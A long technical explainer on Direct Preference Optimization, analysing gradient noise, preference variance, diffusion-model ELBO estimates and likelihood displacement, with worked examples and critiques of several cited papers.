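Noise can also do damage too gradually to notice in a single step. Huang and colleagues study a model trained repeatedly on its own sampled responses, all of which receive a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn and the average gradient is zero. In the two-response example, with a learning rate of 1, one step moves the probability of A from 0.5 to either 0.62 or 0.38. The average probability is still 0.5, but either way the entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, has dropped from 1 bit to 0.96. The next step starts from this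 less even policy. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is concave along the possible updates, and in their experiments it fell even when every response received a reward of −1.

Subtracting the average reward would stop this particular drift, because every advantage would be zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, some noise always remains, and it alters the policy that generates the next batch. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this feedback loop because its pairs stay the same however the policy drifts. The loop returns if developers run DPO in rounds, sampling new pairs from the current policy each time.

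## How noisy is the DPO gradient in practice?

Researchers have found that the size of DPO's gradient varies considerably from one preference pair to the next, but their results don't show how reliably a batch's gradient points in the right direction. Algebra helps fill this gap by showing where gradient noise can come from at each stage of training.

### Two sources of noise in a batch

For the $i$-th pair in a batch, write $w_i$ for the scalar weight $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ and $g_i$ for the difference between the two log-probability gradients. A batch of $B$ pairs then gives the update direction

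$$\hat G = \frac{\beta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\, g_i$$

If each pair is drawn independently from the dataset, the variance of $\hat G$ is $\beta^2/B$ times the variance of $wg$ for a single pair. The gradient estimate from a batch of 64 pairs therefore has an eighth of the standard deviation of the estimate from one pair. Since $g$ has an entry for every parameter, "variance" here means the sum of the variances of the entries, written $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}$.

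*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* splits this variance into two parts. When $w$ and $g$ are independent,

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(wg) = \mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 - \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\|\mathbb{E}g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathbb{E}\|g\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$$

The first term on the right is the noise that would remain if every pair had the average weight. The second is the noise that unequal weights add.

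At the first step every weight is 0.5, so the second term is zero and all the noise comes from the log-probability gradients. The weights spread out as training proceeds, but the second term matters little until they differ widely. Suppose the $g_i$ mostly cancel on average, so that $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$ is close to $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$. The second term is then $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\mathbb{E}[w]^2$ times the first. If half the pairs have a weight of 0.5 and the other half have fallen to 0.1, which takes a margin of 22 when beta is 0.1, this ratio is 0.44. If 90% of pairs have fallen to 0.01 and the rest are at 0.5, it is about 6. Unequal weights can therefore cause most of the noise late in training, when the model has fitted most pairs and nearly all of the gradient comes from the few it has not, some of which may be mislabelled.

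The split assumes that $w$ and $g$ are independent. The researchers infer this from a low correlation (0.12) between two measures of how difficult each training example is, which is weak support because $w$ and $g$ also depend on the policy. They also estimate that the neglected terms made up less than 8% of the variance in their runs, which is better evidence. Still, training should create some dependence. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on one pair changes that pair's margin by about $\eta\beta w\|g\|^2$, so the pairs with the largest $\|g\|$ gain margin fastest and their weight $w$ falls soonest.

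### Measurements on UltraFeedback

The same researchers trained a standard DPO model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs with preferences derived from GPT-4's quality scores. They sorted the examples by two measures. To gauge a prompt's complexity, they sampled ten responses from the reference policy and computed how much the responses differed in perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds a text. A pair's distinguishability is the gap between GPT-4's scores for its two responses. They divided each measure into thirds and recorded the variance of the gradient's length in each of the nine groups, averaged over five random seeds (all values × 10⁻⁴):

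| Prompt complexity | Low distinguishability | Middle | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Middle | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| High | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

The largest variance is 5.4 times the smallest, which makes the largest standard deviation 2.3 times the smallest. The researchers interpret this as the difference between the easiest and the hardest examples. They attribute it to complex prompts, which make $g$ vary more, and to pairs of similar quality, which make $w$ vary more.

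The column labels cast doubt on the second half of this account. By the definition of distinguishability, the right-hand column should contain the easiest pairs to tell apart, yet it has the most variance. Elsewhere the researchers number the groups so that a higher rank means a less clear preference. If "high" in the labels refers to that rank, the table fits their account, but they do not say which meaning they intend.

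Their reasoning about the weights is also doubtful. They argue that when two responses are similar, the margin fluctuates near zero and the weight swings between values near 0 and 1. But a margin near zero gives a weight near 0.5. With beta at 0.1, as in their runs, margins between −5 and 5 give weights between 0.38 and 0.62, so the weights would vary widely only if the margins did too.

Another problem is that variance in the gradient's length is different from variance of the gradient itself. Two gradients of equal length that point in opposite directions have no variance in length, but they average to zero, so they are all noise. The researchers do not report the average gradient either, so readers cannot compute a signal-to-noise ratio from the table. The table does show that pairs differ in the length of their gradients, and that these differences are larger for complex prompts.

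The main experiments in the same work provide a more useful measure, the spread of results across repeated runs, which the original DPO paper did not report. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with standard DPO under five seeds. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the models averaged 8.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 7.52 and 0.06 for the SFT baseline. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, DPO won 35.2% of comparisons with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with 28.4% and 0.9 for the baseline. DPO's gains were many times larger than the spread, which was about the same as the baseline's, so any gradient noise averaged out over these runs. This is good evidence that training is repeatable, though only for one learning rate and one value of beta.

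The team also presented the examples in order of difficulty, which raised the scores to 8.48 and 41.2%. Assigning examples to the stages at random gave 8.08 and 34.5%, so the ordering itself helped. The team designed the ordering to reduce gradient variance but did not report that variance for the reordered runs. The same ordering also raised GRPO's Arena-Hard score from 37.5% to 40.8%, so its benefit may have little to do with DPO's gradient in particular.

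### Preference variance and the size of the gradient

A prompt whose possible responses are all about equally good gives DPO little to learn. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* tries to make this precise. Take two responses sampled independently from the policy, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability, according to DPO's log-ratios, that the first is better. The preference variance of a prompt, $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]$, is the variance of $p_\theta$ over such pairs. It is zero when the policy treats every comparison as a coin toss, and it can never exceed 0.25. The main theorem bounds the length of the average gradient for one prompt:

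$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 8\,\beta\, L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the largest amount by which the model's logits change when its parameters change.

The proof splits the pairs by whether $p_\theta$ is within a distance $c$ of one half. Pairs at exactly one half contribute nothing on average, because each response is as likely to come first as second and the two cases cancel. Pairs within $c$ contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of the pairs lies further away, and these contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$. Setting $c = (2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$ minimises the sum and gives a constant of about 7.56, which the researchers round up to 8.

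The cancellation works only because the proof draws both responses from the policy and ignores the labels. At the first step, every $p_\theta$ equals one half and the preference variance is zero, so the bound implies that the gradient is zero and the model can never start learning. Real DPO does start, because a label decides which response counts as preferred. In the earlier two-response example, the first gradient averaged 0.023.

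The argument can be repaired for the first step. If $p^*$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$, the average gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^* - \tfrac12)\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x))\big]$$

and the same steps bound it by the variance of $p^*$. What matters at the start is therefore how much the labellers' preferences vary, since the policy has none yet.

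In their experiments, the researchers did something close to this by sampling five responses per prompt and computing the preference probabilities with a separate reward model. Their second theorem justifies this substitution by adding an error term to the bound. That term includes twice the largest disagreement, over all responses, between the reward model and DPO's implied reward. A disagreement of 0.125 on a single response makes the error term as large as the maximum possible preference variance, so the theorem then gives no information.

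The experiments are more convincing than the theorems. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. For each prompt they paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They did this with prompts from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-controlled win rates (adjusted for judges' preference for long answers) were:

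| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The standard errors are 1 to 2 percentage points, so several of these gaps could be chance. But the highest half also beat the lowest half on raw win rate and on Arena-Hard for every model and dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In a separate test with UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the tenth of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. Training loss also fell faster on the highest half, which is consistent with larger gradients, but the researchers plotted losses and margins and did not measure gradients.

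These results concern the size of the average gradient, not its variance. If the two responses in the earlier example were equally good, half the labels would favour each one. With beta at 0.1, each pair would contribute either 0.05 or −0.05 to the logit's update. The average would be zero and the standard deviation 0.05, compared with 0.044 when one response was better by a point. A prompt with no preference variance thus gives the smallest average gradient and the most noise. Discarding such prompts may help both because it removes noise and because it leaves room for larger updates.

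### Why longer responses produce larger gradients

The factor $L$ appears in the bound because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. How fast this sum grows as the response gets longer depends on whether the tokens' gradients point the same way. Suppose each token's gradient has length 1. If they are all perpendicular to one another, the sum has length 10 for a 100-token response and 20 for a 400-token response. If they all point in the same direction, the lengths are 100 and 400. The bound allows for the second case, so it limits how large the gradient can be but does not estimate its typical size.

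The gradient grows at the slower rate when the policy samples the response itself. Each token's gradient then averages zero given the text before it, so the dot products between different tokens' gradients also average zero, and the expected squared norm of the total is the sum of the tokens' expected squared norms. This is not guaranteed for a response from a person or another model. If the writer keeps choosing words to which the policy assigns low probability, many of the tokens' gradients may share a direction, and the norm of the total can grow almost in proportion to the response's length. DPO often trains on such responses, whereas policy-gradient methods train mainly on the policy's own samples.

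Mixing response lengths adds to the noise even in the milder case. If half the pairs contain responses of 100 tokens and half contain responses of 400, the long pairs supply 80% of the mean squared gradient norm $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradient, which removes the overall scale but not the difference between long and short pairs in the same batch. The scalar weight partly corrects this difference later, because a pair with four times the squared gradient norm gains margin about four times as fast at first, so its weight falls sooner.

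Length could also explain part of the pattern on UltraFeedback. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* does not control for response length in its table of gradient variances, and lists length among the factors that its two measures may miss. The paper also tests SimPO, which removes the growth with length by using the average log-probability per token. SimPO scored 8.18 on MT-Bench against 8.15 for DPO, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds. But SimPO also drops the reference policy, so this comparison is weak evidence about length alone.

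### When the log-probabilities are themselves estimates

Developers can compute the exact log-probability of a response under an ordinary language model, which generates text from left to right. They can't do this for a masked diffusion model, which starts with every token hidden and fills the tokens in over several steps, so they use a lower bound on the log-probability instead (the evidence lower bound, or ELBO). The ELBO is an average over random choices of how many tokens to hide and which ones. Developers estimate it by sampling a few maskings, which brings sampling noise back into DPO.

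Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, worked out what this noise does. DPO needs four estimates for each pair, one from the policy and one from the reference policy for each response. Writing $\hat{\mathcal B}$ for an estimate, the quantity that replaces $\beta m_\theta$ is

$$\hat s = \beta\big[\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_w) - \hat{\mathcal B}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_l) - \hat{\mathcal B}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

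The estimate $\hat s$ is correct on average, but the loss computed from it isn't, because $-\log\sigma$ is curved. If the true value is 0 and the estimate is 2 or −2 with equal probability, the loss is 0.13 or 2.13. The average is 1.13, whereas the true loss is 0.69. The variance of the loss on a batch of $B$ pairs splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal L}) = \frac{1}{B}\big(V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{pref}}\big)$$

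$V_{\text{data}}$ comes from the choice of pairs in the batch, and every method that trains on preference pairs has it. $V_{\text{pref}}$ comes from the random maskings. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most the average standard deviation of $\hat s$, and that $V_{\text{pref}}$ is at most four times the average variance of $\hat s$. A similar result holds for the gradient. Making $\hat s$ less noisy therefore limits both the bias and $V_{\text{pref}}$, and they propose three ways to do it.

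The obvious way to reduce the variance is to sample more maskings, since the variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to their number. For a fixed number of maskings, drawing a new masking level for each one works best, because maskings at the same level carry overlapping information. The last technique is to use the same maskings for the policy and the reference policy. The two models start out identical and stay similar, so their errors are alike and mostly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. At the first step the errors cancel completely, and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5, as in ordinary DPO.

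They tested these choices on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, using 350,000 preference pairs. GSM8K is a set of mathematics word problems, and HumanEval tests coding:

| Maskings per estimate | Variance of $\hat s$ | $V_{\text{pref}}$, loss | $V_{\text{pref}}$, gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 0.087 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
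| 4, all at one level | 7.3 | 0.032 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at separate levels | 2.2 | 0.0031 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 4, at separate levels, not shared with the reference | 2183.7 | 62.0 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| 8, at separate levels | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |

Drawing separate maskings for the reference policy multiplied the variance of $\hat s$ by about a thousand, but the variance of the gradient by only four. A likely reason is that the weight in DPO's gradient stays between 0 and 1, however wrong $\hat s$ is. This makes DPO fairly tolerant of bad estimates. The loss itself can grow without limit, so a loss curve can look far noisier than the updates behind it.

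The main results of Zhu and colleagues compare the final model, trained with eight maskings, with the SFT model it started from. Scores rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, from 49.4 to 52.4 on HumanEval and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard. Preference training with a single masking accounts for 1.5, 1.2 and 3.5 points of these gains, so reducing the variance added about 3.2, 1.8 and 0.8 points, using about eight times as much computation as a single masking. The relationship between noise and quality was not consistent, as the run with unshared maskings had the worst score on HumanEval but the best on Arena-Hard. Each setting has only one score, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

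Ordinary language models compute exact log-probabilities, so the bias and $V_{\text{pref}}$ both disappear. DPO's freedom from sampling noise during training therefore depends on the model as well as the loss, and DPO loses it with models that cannot compute them exactly.

### The claim that DPO's updates are noisier than PPO's

Ma and colleagues claim that PPO's updates are steadier than DPO's and that DPO is more sensitive to label errors, but neither claim follows from the inequalities in the two theorems they prove.

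For each response $i$ to a prompt, let $b_i$ be the number of comparisons against the other responses that it should win according to the labels, let $a_i$ be the number the policy predicts it will win, and let $S_i = b_i - a_i$. If beta is 1, pairs are sampled uniformly and gradients are nearly perpendicular, one epoch of DPO changes the response's logit in proportion to $S_i$. Ma and colleagues compare this with a "balanced" loss, whose derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the two responses in a pair are equal and opposite. Under that loss, the change is roughly proportional to $p_iS_i$, where $p_i$ is the response's current probability.

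The balanced loss represents PPO because PPO's reward-model loss is balanced in this sense. By their definition, however, PPO's policy loss is not balanced, because it favours the preferred response. They assert that the analysis extends to the policy loss but do not carry out that analysis.

Their Theorem 4 assumes that responses the policy finds likelier also win more often according to the labels. It then states that

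$$\mathrm{Var}[p_iS_i] - \mathrm{Var}[S_i]\,\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] \;\ge\; 2\big(\mathrm{Cov}[a_i,b_i]\,\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - \mathrm{Cov}[a_ip_i,\,b_ip_i]\big)$$

The factor $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ puts the two variances on the same scale. The PPO-like updates vary more if the right side of this lower bound is positive, but if it is negative, the bound does not determine which updates vary more.

PPO-like updates can vary more than DPO's even when the theorem's assumption holds. Suppose the policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which implies that the first beats each of the others 75% of the time. In the labels, the first beats each of them 95% of the time, and the other two are equally good. The values of $S_i$ are then 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.080. The values of $p_iS_i$ are 0.24, −0.04 and −0.04, with a variance of 0.119 after rescaling. The variance of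 the PPO-like updates is therefore about 50% higher than DPO's. With only two responses, the PPO-like updates never vary more than DPO's, so neither method is steadier in general.

Theorem 5 adds a small random error to the labels. With $S_i^*$ for the value without the error, it states that

$$\big(\mathrm{Var}[S_i] - \mathrm{Var}[S_i^*]\big)\,\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}[p_iS_i] - \mathrm{Var}[p_iS_i^*]$$

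On the common scale, the left side of the inequality is the variance that the label error adds to DPO's updates, and the right side is the variance it adds to the PPO-like updates. The inequality therefore implies that DPO is no more sensitive to label errors than the balanced loss, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues conclude.

Their experiments on language models do not settle the matter, because none of them trained a model with PPO or measured gradient variance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and with several rebalanced versions of its loss. The best version improved both helpfulness and harmlessness on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers, so changing the balance between the two responses can be useful. Another version trained erratically, with sudden jumps in its validation loss.

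The other evidence has the same gap, because *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* applied its curriculum to both GRPO and DPO but gives gradient measurements only for DPO. A direct test would start DPO and PPO from the same checkpoint and use the same reward model for DPO's labels and PPO's rewards. It would compute each method's gradient on many batches containing the same number of responses, then compare the length of the average gradient with the spread around it. It would also need to repeat this at several points in training, because at the first step DPO weights all pairs equally and PPO's value model is probably at its least accurate.

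## Why can the loss fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely?

The DPO loss measures how far the policy has come to favour the preferred response over the rejected one, not how likely either response is. Both can therefore become less likely while the loss falls, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls proportionally more. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood displacement, a term it takes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin and colleagues, 2024). Displacement happens because a language model uses the same parameters for many different responses.

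### A lower loss with a less likely preferred response

Suppose a policy initially gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.10 each, and all other responses share the remaining 0.80. The margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the preferred response has a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.001. Their log-ratios are −0.69 and −4.61, so the margin is 3.91. With beta at 0.1, the loss has fallen to 0.517, even though the preferred response is half as likely as before. The other responses now share 0.949 of the probability.

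The loss would also be 0.517 if the preferred response had a probability of 0.90 and the rejected one 0.018. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the loss so that the policy appears only in the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. This ratio is 50 in both cases, so the loss is the same. Pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero can increase the ratio without limit, even if the preferred response's probability is falling too.

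The margin grows by 0.69 each time the preferred response's probability doubles or the rejected one's halves. A preferred response's probability that starts at 0.10 can double only three times, to 0.80, while the rejected one's can keep halving indefinitely. This asymmetry matters less for real text, because a long response starts with a tiny probability that can double many times.

### Equal in log-probability, unequal in probability

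The loss reacts with equal strength to the two log-probabilities, but not to the probabilities themselves:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

When the preferred response has a probability of 0.05 and the rejected response 0.001, the loss is 50 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the preferred one's. Jian and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Feng and colleagues (2024) of DPO's gradient field, the pattern these sensitivities form across all combinations of the two probabilities.

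Cho and colleagues conclude from the slopes that the rejected response can come to dominate training. They also conclude that updates become unbounded as its probability approaches zero, but this does not hold for a language model, which adjusts logits and computes probabilities from them. If a response has its own logit, its probability $\pi$ changes at a rate of $\pi(1-\pi)$ as that logit rises. The factor $\pi$ cancels the $1/\pi$ in the slope, so the gradient stays bounded.

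In fact, if every response had its own logit, DPO could not lower the preferred response at all. The gradient of the margin would be 1 for the preferred response's logit, −1 for the rejected one's and 0 for all the others. A small step of size $c$ would therefore change the preferred response's log-probability by

$$c\,\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

which is never negative. The shape of the loss is thus only part of the explanation.

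### How shared parameters lower the preferred response

Now suppose a single parameter controls both responses. Decreasing it lowers the preferred response's logit a little, lowers the rejected response's logit 5.5 times as much, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The model can increase the margin only in this way, so DPO decreases the parameter. The table compares the two models at the same loss.

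| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| After training, a separate logit for each response | 0.46 | 0.009 | 0.53 | 0.517 |
| After training, one shared parameter | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.517 |

A language model lies between these extremes, with billions of parameters that nearly all affect both responses. Jian and colleagues work out when the preferred response falls in this general case. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step

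$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The preferred response's log-probability falls when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the log-probabilities change in proportion to −0.6 for the preferred response and −2.4 for the rejected one, so the margin still grows in proportion to 1.8.

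For the preferred response to become less likely, the rejected response must have the longer gradient, in addition to the similarity that Jian and colleagues emphasise. If the two gradients have the same length, $g_w\cdot g_l$ cannot exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. The rejected gradient is more likely to be the longer one as training goes on, because unlikely tokens tend to have longer gradients than likely ones, and DPO keeps making the rejected tokens less likely.

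That may explain what Jian and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The likelihood of the preferred responses rose slowly at first and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. The quantity $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$ changed from positive to negative over the run, as expected from their formula.

Two earlier explanations cover narrower cases. According to Jian and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) dealt with pairs of highly similar responses, and Razin and colleagues proved their results for single-token responses. The newer formula has neither restriction, but it describes one small step on one pair. A real run also includes steps on thousands of other pairs, any of which can make this pair's preferred response less likely.

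Jian and colleagues also claim that the preferred response's probability always changes more favourably than the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. For example, a step with the same two gradients might change the preferred response's log-probability by −0.06 and the rejected one's by −0.24. If their probabilities start at 0.50 and 0.01, the preferred response loses about 0.03 and the rejected one only about 0.002. The log-probability margin grows, but the difference between the two probabilities shrinks.

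### Responses that share most of their text

When two responses begin with the same words, the log-probability of those words appears in both log-ratios and cancels. The DPO loss therefore does not penalise a shared opening for becoming less likely. If the responses share their first 20 tokens and the probability of each of these drops from 0.9 to 0.8, both responses become about ten times less likely and the loss does not change.

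In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study a task where the preferred and rejected outputs are so similar that nearly everything cancels when they are compared. Their models extract information from text and write it as JSON, a format for structured records made up largely of brackets, field names and punctuation. Many of the rejected outputs are the correct output with a single record altered, deleted or added. The researchers argue that DPO spreads its gradient over formatting tokens that don't matter, and that correct but uncertain tokens can lose probability while the margin grows.

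The first argument can apply only after the two outputs diverge, since the gradients for the shared opening cancel exactly. Later tokens may be identical in both outputs, but the model predicts them from different preceding text, so their gradients cancel only partly. The second argument is plausible, but Fodeh and colleagues plot shares of the gradient, the margin, and the activity of their own remedy, not the probability of the preferred tokens under DPO.

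Their results do show that DPO can be harmful on such data. They trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians, averaging three runs for each. For the main labels, four of the six models had a lower F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. The largest drop was 5.1 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a second task, extracting information from scientific text, DPO mostly gave small improvements.

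### Where the lost probability goes

The probability that the two responses lose may go to a better answer that is not in the data, or to responses the model was already likely to produce. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, emphasise the second possibility, which they call the squeezing effect, a term from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* by Ren and Sutherland.

The effect comes from the way a gradient step lowers a token's probability. A step of size $c$ that makes token $y$ less likely changes the logits at that position by

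$$\Delta z_y = -c\,\big(1-\pi_\theta(y)\big), \qquad \Delta z_v = c\,\pi_\theta(v)\ \text{ for every other token } v$$

The token that is already most likely gets the largest increase. Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 0.01, the most likely token 0.79, and two alternatives 0.10 each. A large step, with $c=1$, lowers the rejected token to 0.002 and each alternative to 0.056, and raises the most likely token to 0.89. The rejected token loses less than 0.01, but the two alternatives together lose almost 0.09, and either might have been a good choice.

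If the rejected token is instead likely, with a probability of 0.50, and the other tokens have 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, the same step lowers it to 0.33 and raises the other three. Pushing down a response therefore does the most damage when the response is already improbable and lowering it further is least useful.

DPO avoids this problem at the first token where the two responses differ. Both tokens follow the same text, so raising the preferred token cancels the increases in other tokens' scores caused by lowering the rejected one. After that, the two responses have different preceding text, so nothing offsets the squeezing at the rejected response's positions. Shared parameters can then spread it to the preferred response and to unrelated ones.

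Jian and colleagues also give a theorem that whenever the preferred response becomes less likely, the response that was most likely before the step must become more likely. This is too strong as a general claim, because both can become less likely. In the one-parameter example, suppose the 0.80 held by other responses is split between two of them. The most likely response has 0.50, and the parameter doesn't affect its logit. The other has 0.30, and its logit moves five times as much as the preferred response's, in the opposite direction. If DPO lowers the parameter until the margin is 0.9, the preferred response falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and the most likely response falls from 0.50 to 0.35, while the response that started at 0.30 rises to 0.57.

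Their experiment shows a milder problem. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and sampled 500 answers. They then trained it with DPO to prefer the five most likely correct answers over five incorrect ones, leaving the model's single most likely answer out of both groups. As intended, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but the answer they had left out also became more likely. Preferred responses therefore do not always become less likely, but other responses can become more likely along with them. The experiment used a single question, so it cannot show how common this is.

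### How large the declines are

Mouiche and Bahi report the most complete set of measurements. They trained Pythia-410M, an open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data for several epochs. On average, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9, which makes them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of rejected responses fell by 26.4. The log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9. That of unrelated responses fell by 27.6, more than that of the rejected responses DPO was meant to suppress. The squeezing effect predicts this pattern, but these measurements come from one small model.

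Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked individual responses while training a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three.

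The pattern was much weaker for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 94% did so again in the second, but only 36% did so in all four. The two experiments used different models and datasets, so either could account for the difference. The steady decline in the Llama run may be partly due to its very low beta of 0.01. At that value, the scalar weight does not drop below 0.01 until the margin reaches about 460, so pairs continue to contribute noticeably to the gradient long after the model has learned to order them correctly.

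Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Their learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times the value Pipano and colleagues used. They measured the total probability of the two responses in each pair. That total fell, as did the probability of each response. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the pairs.

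Cho and colleagues treat this as a shift towards responses unlike the training data, but it is weak evidence of that. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. The preferred and rejected responses therefore had almost no probability to begin with, so their decline moved almost none to other responses. Those other responses also include close paraphrases of the preferred answer. A user would notice a fall in the probability of good answers as a group, but none of these experiments measured that.

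### Why some decline is expected

DPO can lower the preferred responses without anything having gone wrong. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an identity for responses sampled from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

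The KL divergence is positive whenever the two policies differ, so any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses. If a policy that gave two responses a probability of 0.50 each now gives them 0.73 and 0.27, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which average −0.12.

This alone leaves open the possibility that preferred responses could be among those that rise. But developers often make the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The more closely those responses then resemble samples from the reference policy, the better the identity applies to them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses declined. Without it, the average log-ratio showed little trend and the preferred responses stayed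 above their starting probability.

This argument explains why the likelihood falls, but some falls may still be harmful. If the preferred responses were samples from the reference policy, their average fall in log-likelihood would equal the KL divergence between the reference policy and the trained one. A fall of 0.1 would then mean the policy had barely changed, while the fall of 11.9 that Mouiche and Bahi measured would mean it had changed a great deal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues themselves warn that lowering the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses" could cause over-fitting.

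Whether a decline in the preferred responses' probability does harm depends on which responses gain that probability. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests, and both responses in a pair are refusals, one more helpful than the other. If the probability moves to better refusals, the decline is harmless. But if the update lowers the probability of refusals in general, the model may start to comply, and the developer couldn't detect this from the loss or the margin.

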